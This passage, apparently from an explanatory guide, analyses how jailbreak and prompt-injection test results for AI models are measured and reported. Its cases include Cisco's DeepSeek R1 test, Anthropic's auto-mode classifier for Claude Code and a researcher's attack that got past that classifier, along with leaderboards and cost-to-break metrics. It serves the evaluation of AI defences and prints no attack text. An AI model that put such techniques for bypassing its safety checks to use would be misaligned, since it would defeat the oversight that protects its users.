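These results can't show whether R1 is more vulnerable than Meta's Llama. Only two attacks failed across both models, both of them against Llama, and if the models were equally vulnerable, that would happen by chance about one time in four. R1's true rate could be about 13 percentage points higher than Llama's or a few points lower. Yet Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with models that showed "at least partial resistance", although Llama had resisted only two requests. Tangermann did report, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, that Llama had done almost as badly.

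The gap between R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview is a different matter. Their intervals are more than 50 points apart, so chance can't explain it.

GPT-4o is harder to separate from R1 because their intervals overlap slightly, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. All seven failed attacks were on GPT-4o. If each failure had been equally likely to fall on either model, there would have been only a 1 in 64 chance of all seven falling on the same one, so R1 was probably easier to jailbreak. The ten-point gap between Claude and o1-preview, however, could easily be luck.

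Two news outlets reported one of these scores differently. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26% for both o1-preview and Claude, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives Claude 36%. ITPro also reports that attacks on Claude succeeded on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of the rest. That is 7 of 8 cybercrime requests and 11 of the other 42, or 18 of 50 in total, which supports the 36% figure.

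### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes in scoring the replies. If Cisco had wrongly marked one of the 50 replies as a success, the corrected result would be 98% and the interval would start at 89%. Cisco used automatic refusal detection with "human oversight" to verify jailbreaks, but didn't publish how many replies people read or how often the detector was wrong.

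Cisco disclosed that it set the temperature to zero for every model, and gave reproducibility as its reason. A lower temperature makes replies less random but doesn't make them more cautious, so ITPro went too far when it took the setting to mean that the models were following their guardrails as strictly as possible.

The biggest gap in Cisco's disclosure is the lack of detail about the attack. Cisco didn't name the algorithm or state how many attempts it made at each request, so another team couldn't repeat the attack. It also gave no baseline rate for the 50 requests. It did report spending under $50, which is less than a dollar per request even if the money covered R1 alone.

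Cisco's ASR was the share of requests for which it found a jailbreak, and the number of tries per request is unknown. SecurityWeek reported that "all of the jailbreak attempts were successful", which doesn't follow. The test used 50 harmful requests, and the algorithm supplied the jailbreaks, but Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described it as 50 common jailbreak prompts.

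Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but ITPro points out that there was no direct evidence of this. A test of finished models can't isolate the effect of training, and Llama's near-identical score is another reason for doubt.

All six scores are now out of date and shouldn't guide anyone choosing a model. The general finding about DeepSeek held up for some time, though. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested a newer version, R1-0528, with a common jailbreaking technique. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. This is better evidence of a gap between DeepSeek and its US competitors than Cisco's 100%, because CAISI doesn't sell guardrails.

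### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers, it published a test it had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. There were no successes in 720 attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 5.83% in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode.

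The calculation for a zero is the one for R1 turned round, with n failures in a row instead of n successes. A true rate can't fall below zero, so statisticians often put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 720 independent attempts, the upper limit is 0.4%. (It would be 0.5% for an interval that leaves 2.5% at each end, like those in the table of Cisco's results.) But ten runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, like the attacks within one of Cisco's multi-turn conversations. If they always do, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the upper limit is 4%.

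Statisticians call such groups of related trials clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for them, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, reports that corrected margins can be more than three times as wide as naive ones. With ten runs per scenario, the corrected margin can be at most √10, or about 3.2, times as wide. For a 0% result, the upper limit on the true success rate can be up to ten times as high, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of independent trials rather than to the square root of that number.

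The right upper limit is somewhere between 0.4% and 4%, but we can't tell where from the zeros, because without any successes we can't see whether successes cluster by scenario. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found no readily available non-Bayesian method suited to small tests with clustered questions. Anthropic's earlier computer-use results for Opus 5 suggest the limit is nearer 4%, since all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario out of 14. A careful writer would report "no successes in ten runs of each of 72 scenarios" and give both limits.

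A test can also return 0% when some scenarios have flaws that attacks rarely exploit. Suppose one scenario in ten has a flaw that an attack exploits one time in 20. The average ASR would be 0.5%, and this test would still find nothing about 5% of the time. An attacker who found one of those flaws could keep trying until the attack worked.

### How firm the comparison with Codex is

The success counts below follow from the published percentages.

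| Model and mode | Successes in 720 attempts | ASR | 95% range if attempts are independent | 95% range if repeats add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three Claude models, auto mode | 0 | 0% | Up to 0.4% | Up to 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 42 | 5.83% | 4% to 8% | 2% to 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 137 | 19.03% | 16% to 22% | 12% to 30% |

If the attempts were independent, 42 successes against none would show a real difference. Because they are clustered by scenario, the strength of the evidence depends on how many scenarios the successes came from. Each scenario had ten runs, so there were at least five. If there were exactly five, chance alone would put all of them on one side about one time in 16. If there were 20, chance could be ruled out. Anthropic could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the results for each scenario.

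The Full Access result is easier to judge. Those 137 successes came from at least 14 scenarios. Anthropic reports an average ASR of 0.09% for its latest models with Claude Code's permission checks also off. Those models were clearly more resistant to this set of attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The three models were so resistant without auto mode that the test can barely show whether auto mode works. Their average attack success rate was 0.09%, with 720 attempts on each model, or about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode reduced those two successes to none, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's Auto-review reduced 137 successes to 42, a drop of about 70%. The test therefore contains better evidence for OpenAI's safety check than for Anthropic's, which is odd for an article promoting auto mode.

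Anthropic's evidence for the check itself comes from other experiments in the same article, none of which produced a 0% result. Auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode still missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, after Anthropic had strengthened it.

Anthropic also discloses several differences between the test and ordinary use:

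- The attacks had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the published results.
- Both agents used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.
- GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its "max" reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high".
- OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published.

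It isn't clear which models the choice of Opus 4.7 favoured. Attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make the 0% results more impressive. But Anthropic would also have had good reason to fix Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its successors. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic so Anthropic couldn't train its models on them, which is a strength of the test.

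In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection in coding agents, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection claim before relying on it.

### Three out of five, and four out of five

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's article appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack had three variants, each run five times, and Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they succeeded three, three and four times.

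| Result | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |

These intervals are too wide to show whether one variant works better than another. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* opens with "up to 80%", which is the best result from three small samples. Together, the three samples had ten successes in 15 runs, or 67%.

Rehberger called the numbers "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which seems right. The runs are strong evidence that the attack worked repeatedly, but they are poor evidence of its exact success rate.

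According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company also called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The Next Web found no later public response from Anthropic. The reply is consistent with the end of the company's August article, which warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. It is less consistent with the article's prominent zero, which many readers will have taken as close to a guarantee.

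### Why both results can be true

Bad luck in the Trajectory Labs test can't explain why the two results differ. Even if the true success rate for its kind of attack was 4%, the most pessimistic limit, an attack of that strength would succeed at least three times in only about six of every 10,000 sets of five runs. Rehberger's attack must have been much stronger against this target than the attacks on the list.

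Trajectory Labs used a fixed sample of existing attacks, so the confidence interval describes how Opus 5 would do against more attacks of the same kind. Rehberger could study the finished product and look for something that wasn't in the sample. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection. If so, even a perfect test of prompt injections could have missed it, and running each scenario 100 times instead of ten wouldn't have helped.

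The same gap can appear within a single study. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that was put to it plainly, yet attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

This is why government evaluators at NIST's CAISI concluded from their experiments on hijacked agents that "evaluations need to be adaptive". In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attack based on how the system responds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated version that uses reinforcement learning to find new attacks on the company's own browser agent before criminals do.

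Apollo Research's work on auto mode combined the two approaches. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Retesting only the attacks Anthropic had studied would probably have made the improvement look larger.

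Fixed lists are still better for comparing products, because every product faces the same attacks. An adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill and how long they keep trying, so Rehberger's success against Claude Code is no evidence that Codex is safer. The formulas above also assume that the tests are a fair sample of some larger set of attacks, so they don't suit adaptive results, where someone refines an attack until it works.

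A better attack is much more likely to overturn a 0% result than a 100% one. If Cisco judged R1's responses correctly, a better attack could only have confirmed its 100% result. A 0% from a fixed list of attacks can become out of date as soon as somebody invents one that isn't on the list, even if the product never changes. A buyer who sees a 0% should ask when the testers wrote the attacks, and whether anyone skilled has since spent a week trying to break the finished product.

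## Set up a comparison that holds

To rank two products by attack success rate (ASR), a buyer should test both in the same way or use a public test that covers both.

### Decide what to compare

A test can rank models, protective products or attack methods. Each of these needs different parts of the test to stay the same.

| Comparison | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Goals, success criteria, system prompt, the attacker's skill and budget | The model, with any filters its provider always runs |
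| Protective products | The model behind them, system prompt, goals, the attacker's budget, false positive rate | The product |
| Attack methods | The target's whole configuration, goals, judge, budget, what the attacker can see | The method |

It is fair to test every model with the same list of prompts, provided that nobody tuned the list to one of them. An attacker who adapts to the replies will send different prompts to each model, and the comparison is still fair if the attacker has the same time and money for each. A buyer choosing between commercial services should test them with the providers' filters on, because the filters are part of what customers get.

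The tester should run every guardrail with the same model, since a weak guardrail on a cautious model can look better than a strong one on a lax model. The tester should also adjust the guardrails until they block the same share of harmless messages. If a product has no such setting, the tester should publish both the share of attacks it misses and the share of harmless messages it blocks.

Comparing attack methods takes the most care. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks developed on the target itself from attacks developed on another model and then transferred. The first kind had more access to the target, so a higher ASR doesn't make it the better method. They also distinguish the judge that scores the test from any scorer the attacker uses to choose its best reply. An attacker that can use the final judge to choose will never discard a reply that the judge would have counted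 as a success, so its ASR is at least as high as with any other scorer.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* advertises "leading ASR on frontier models from every provider" for its test of AI agents in office work. A higher ASR than other benchmarks report could come from better attacks, easier goals or a looser definition of success. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to run rival attacks on PromptArmor's tasks, with the same budget and the same check for success.

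### Run the test in eight steps

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples wants to choose between two models for its chatbot.

1. Write the threat model. The bank states which replies count as successes, which harmful requests its goals represent, and what the attacker knows and can spend. Its attacker might be a customer with a login who can't see the system prompt.

2. Fix the goals and category weights before anyone attacks. FAR.AI's leaderboard offers a good model for writing goals. Timm and colleagues wrote 360, half of them plainly malicious and half of them technical requests that would be harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. Two outside experts rated each technical goal. The team also asked the four target models whether each goal was harmful, and 1,439 of the 1,440 answers were yes, although the team counted a blocked question as a yes.

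3. Freeze the configuration. The bank records everything about both systems and tests them in the same week. FAR.AI tested its models in two rounds, two weeks apart, with different limits on the length of replies: 128,000 tokens (fragments of words) for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found that the lower limit might have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies, so this difference hardly mattered.

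4. Set an equal budget in both attempts and money. A limit on attempts alone ignores the cost of preparing an attack. A limit on money alone buys more attempts against whichever model is cheaper to run. If people write the attacks, half of them should start with each model, because they will bring what they learn on the first to the second.

5. Use one judge, and have people check a sample of its verdicts on each system.

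6. Run the baseline with the same number of attempts. Timm and colleagues sent each goal ten times with no jailbreak. At least one reply succeeded on 15 of the 360 goals for Grok 4.5, one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for Fable 5. They also recorded where the refusals came from. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Fable 5 before the model wrote anything, so that zero describes the filters and reveals nothing about the model behind them.

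7. Log every attempt, including the full reply, the settings, the verdict, the cost and any error. With the log, the bank can recalculate the ASR for a smaller number of attempts or rescore everything with a better judge.

8. Report the counts and intervals by category, and correct the intervals if several tests share a scenario.

### How many goals the test needs

Before paying for a test, the bank should work out whether it could detect the difference it cares about. The standard calculation accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. It also sets the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. At the customary 80%, the number of goals each system needs is about

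n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true ASRs. The 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks. For ASRs of 10% and 15%, that gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 goals.

| True ASRs | Goals needed per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |

With its 200 goals, the bank could expect to tell a 10% attack success rate from a 20% one, but would probably miss the difference between 10% and 15%. The goals also have to be independent, so rewordings of one request don't count as separate goals.

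The formula assumes that each system faces different goals. If both face the same ones, the bank can compare them goal by goal, and only the goals on which the results differ affect the answer. The number needed is then roughly

n = 7.85 × D ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where D is the share of goals that the attacker reaches on one system but not the other. Suppose the attacker reaches 7% of the goals on both models, 3% only on the first and 8% only on the second. The ASRs are still 10% and 15%, but D is 11%, so about 345 goals are enough. If success on one model said nothing about success on the other, D would be 22% and the saving would disappear. A small pilot test can estimate D.

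These numbers apply to each category the bank wants an answer for. To tell 10% from 15% separately for fraud, data leaks, financial advice and hate speech, it would need about 680 goals for each, or fewer with shared goals. Most buyers can't test that many, so they will be able to detect only large differences.

Large companies can also expect too much of a sample. Conley and Chang recommend holding back a release if its ASR rises by three percentage points in one of the worst categories. They took that threshold from the largest margin of error in their single-turn results, which used 2,006 prompts per model. Telling an ASR of 25% from one of 28% takes about 3,400 prompts per version, and a single category contains only a fraction of the 2,006. Using the same prompts for both versions would help, but chance alone would still often trigger the rule.

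### What to ask a vendor for

A buyer who can't run a test can ask the vendor for the facts that a comparison depends on:

- the unit counted, with the number of successes and tests in each category
- the number of attempts and turns, the stopping rule and the cost
- where the goals came from, and whether the vendor chose any of them because attacks had already succeeded
- the exact configuration attacked and the dates of the test
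- the criterion for success, the judge, and its error rates on replies that people labelled
- the baseline rate with the same number of attempts
- for a protective product, the share of harmless messages it blocks
- who paid for the test, and which results the vendor left out

A vendor may decline because it promised a client confidentiality or because it never recorded the data, so a refusal doesn't show that its figure is wrong. The buyer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement and ask again.

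If the unit, the number of attempts or the judge is still missing, the buyer should leave the percentage out of any ranking. The same goes for an attack method's ASR without a baseline, and for a guardrail's detection rate without its false positive rate.

### Five public tests in late 2026

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers publish scores for their models' capabilities, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks is sparse. Several organisations now run their own tests on many models. Besides FAR.AI's leaderboard, these tests include Gray Swan's tracker, Cisco's leaderboard and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The newest is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

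| Test | Unit | Judge | Configuration | Funding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, by Timm and colleagues | Attacker's cost to find one jailbreak that works on 75% of goals in an area | Three automated checks, compared with 600 human labels | Public APIs, filters on, mostly high reasoning | Nonprofit; the report names no funder | Attacks don't adapt to the target |
| Gray Swan | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Not named on the main page | Main page gives only the model | Company that sells evaluations to developers | Outsiders can't inspect the private test items |
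| Artificial Analysis | Weighted mean of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered | Scores refusal or compliance | Closed models with their providers' filters, open ones without | Benchmarking company, with industry partners | Treats open and closed models differently |
| Cisco, by Conley and Chang | Successes per prompt or per multi-turn attack | Labels from an existing dataset | Models without system prompts or added filters | Cisco, which sells AI protection | One score averages two different tests |
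| MLCommons | Share of replies that break its safety standard, plain and under attack | Its own evaluator | Publicly available systems | Industry consortium | Version 0.5 withholds the systems' names |

The Safety Index is the only one of the five whose headline score also counts harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. One of its five parts is a version of an older test, *FORTRESS* (2025), which shows how much a model's caution and helpfulness can differ. On a scale where 100 is worst, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for refusing harmless requests, while DeepSeek R1 scored 78.05 for risk and 0.06 for refusals. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2, so a cautious model doesn't have to refuse as many harmless requests as Claude did then.

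The index gives refusals more weight than helpful answers, and it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. That is sensible for a first version, but the bank would learn nothing from it about bad financial advice. The index also tests open models without safety classifiers, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave them off. Those results may not apply to a bank that runs an open model behind its own guardrail. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks published with the index, and Cisco, CrowdStrike and Gray Swan supported it. All five sell AI models or security, which is a reason to check the choice of harms but isn't evidence that anyone altered a score.

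Gray Swan has a more direct conflict of interest. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers model developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. The company has published an independence policy.

Many of Gray Swan's attacks come from public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the latest version. For its November contest, Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 participants broke a model. The 2.8% therefore covers both experts and beginners, so a skilled attacker would probably do better.

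MLCommons set out to create a common standard, according to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In version 0.5, none of the 39 systems scored better under attack than on plain requests, and none earned a security grade above "Good". MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so the results describe the industry in 2025 but can't help anyone choose a product.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also runs every model on the same tests. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages results from six of those tests into one score from 0 to 100.

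### Price a break in dollars

Success rates aren't useful for ranking systems when attackers eventually break all of them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, a success rate of 100%, but the effort varied widely. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

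FAR.AI measures effort in money. Its basic formula is

cost = price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts per jailbreak

The imagined attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests and keeps it only if at least four succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining jailbreak on about 100 requests and stops at the first that works on 75% of them. Suppose an attempt costs one cent, one jailbreak in 50 reaches that 75% rate, and one in ten passes the first check. Each jailbreak then takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, attempts, and testing 50 costs $8.75. Timm and colleagues add a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick expose the same weakness.

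The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* prices breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber attacks at $24 and calls this the model's weakest area. The full report puts the same break at $206 for the attacker just described, and at $954 for one who skips the quick check. The $24 appears to be everything FAR.AI spent divided by the number of working jailbreaks it found. The method also changes how the areas rank. On the $206 measure, cyber attacks were the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok broke, and chemical weapons were the cheapest, at $102.

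The ranking of the models is much more robust. When Timm and colleagues varied the main assumptions, Grok 4.5 always cost the least to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never broke.

FAR.AI reports the same cost for both of those models, more than $14,200. This is a statistical lower bound, like the limits for a 0% result, so it can't show which model is stronger. It also assumes an attacker who tries ready-made combinations at random. FAR.AI left out attacks that learn from the target's replies, which it considers especially effective against the strongest models. Even without those attacks, skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations worked on at least 75% of the goals in some area, compared with 385 of 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

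These prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so none of them is what a criminal would pay. They are useful for comparing models and for judging whether a defence has made an attack ten times harder or only slightly harder.

### One model, six results

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in FAR.AI's tests and in two of the prompt injection tests discussed earlier. Anthropic published both prompt injection tests, using Gray Swan's benchmark for one and hiring Trajectory Labs for the other.

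| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, plain harmful requests | 10 per goal | 1 of 360 goals, 0.3% |
| FAR.AI, jailbreaks | 1,500 jailbreaks | None worked on 75% of goals in any area |
| Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection | 1 | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex with Auto-review | 10 per scenario, counted singly | 5.83% |
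| Trajectory Labs, Codex with Full Access | 10 per scenario, counted singly | 19.03% |

Headlines about the same model could range from "unbroken" to "one attack in five gets through." Most of the difference comes from the kind of attack. FAR.AI asked for help with weapons and hacking, for which OpenAI runs dedicated filters, while the other tests used prompt injections. FAR.AI's threshold also matters, because a jailbreak that worked on half the goals in an area would still have counted as a failure there. The rest comes from the number of attempts and Codex's permission settings.

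Two tests can also differ on which model is safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano practically tied in Cisco's multi-turn test. AInauten's *A dynamic benchmark measuring the cost to break AI agents* summarises a test of the same two models as agents, in which an automated attacker had to spend an average of $10.21 to break Haiku but only $1.15 to break Nano. Both results may be right, because Cisco measured how often attacks on the bare models succeeded, while the other test measured how much money it took to break agents. A bank building an agent should give more weight to the second test.

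Two reports can seem to disagree only because they tested different versions of a model. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a score of 93.31 against 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the easiest to break of the four current models it tested. The developer may have fixed the weaknesses between versions, or F5's attacks may be easier to resist. Nobody can tell which until F5 or FAR.AI tests the other's version.

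### The case against standard tests

Fixed tests become outdated. All four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard at its launch in July 2026 had successors by December, and attackers invent new methods at least as quickly. Organisers can add new models and attacks, as FAR.AI has promised to do and Gray Swan does through its contests. But each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, as happened between the two versions of the MLCommons benchmark. Running both versions of a test on a few of the same models would show how much of any change in scores came from the test itself.

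Developers can also train their models on a known test until the score no longer reflects how the models handle other attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, so readers have to trust it. FAR.AI instead draws random jailbreaks from more than 100 million possible combinations of 67 known techniques, so a developer can't block them one at a time. If a developer learns to resist the techniques themselves, its customers are safer, which is what FAR.AI wants, but the score still doesn't measure how the model would handle a technique outside the 67.

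Better scores on fixed tests may not reflect work on safety. Conley and Chang cite an analysis finding that results on fixed attacks tend to rise with a model's general ability, while results against adaptive attackers mostly don't. Similarly, Davies found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks in the UK institute's tests. Both findings are good reasons to add a period of adaptive attack to any standard test.

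The most serious objection is that disclosure helps attackers. A working jailbreak for weapons requests shouldn't be on a public website, and criminals could use even a ranking to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and sent the full version to the companies before publication. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. Keeping the ranking secret would mostly have kept customers from learning about Grok 4.5's weakness, since an attacker with similar tools could discover it for $58.

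Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers outside such arrangements lack a safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak to the developer, and want a system like the one for software flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from such a system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity rating modelled on the one for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the rating would depend on the abilities a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easily people could use it. A vendor could publish this rating without publishing the jailbreak.

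This objection doesn't justify withholding the facts on the disclosure list, because none of those facts describes an attack. A criminal gains nothing from learning that a vendor made 50 attempts at each goal, or that its judge misses a fifth of successful attacks.
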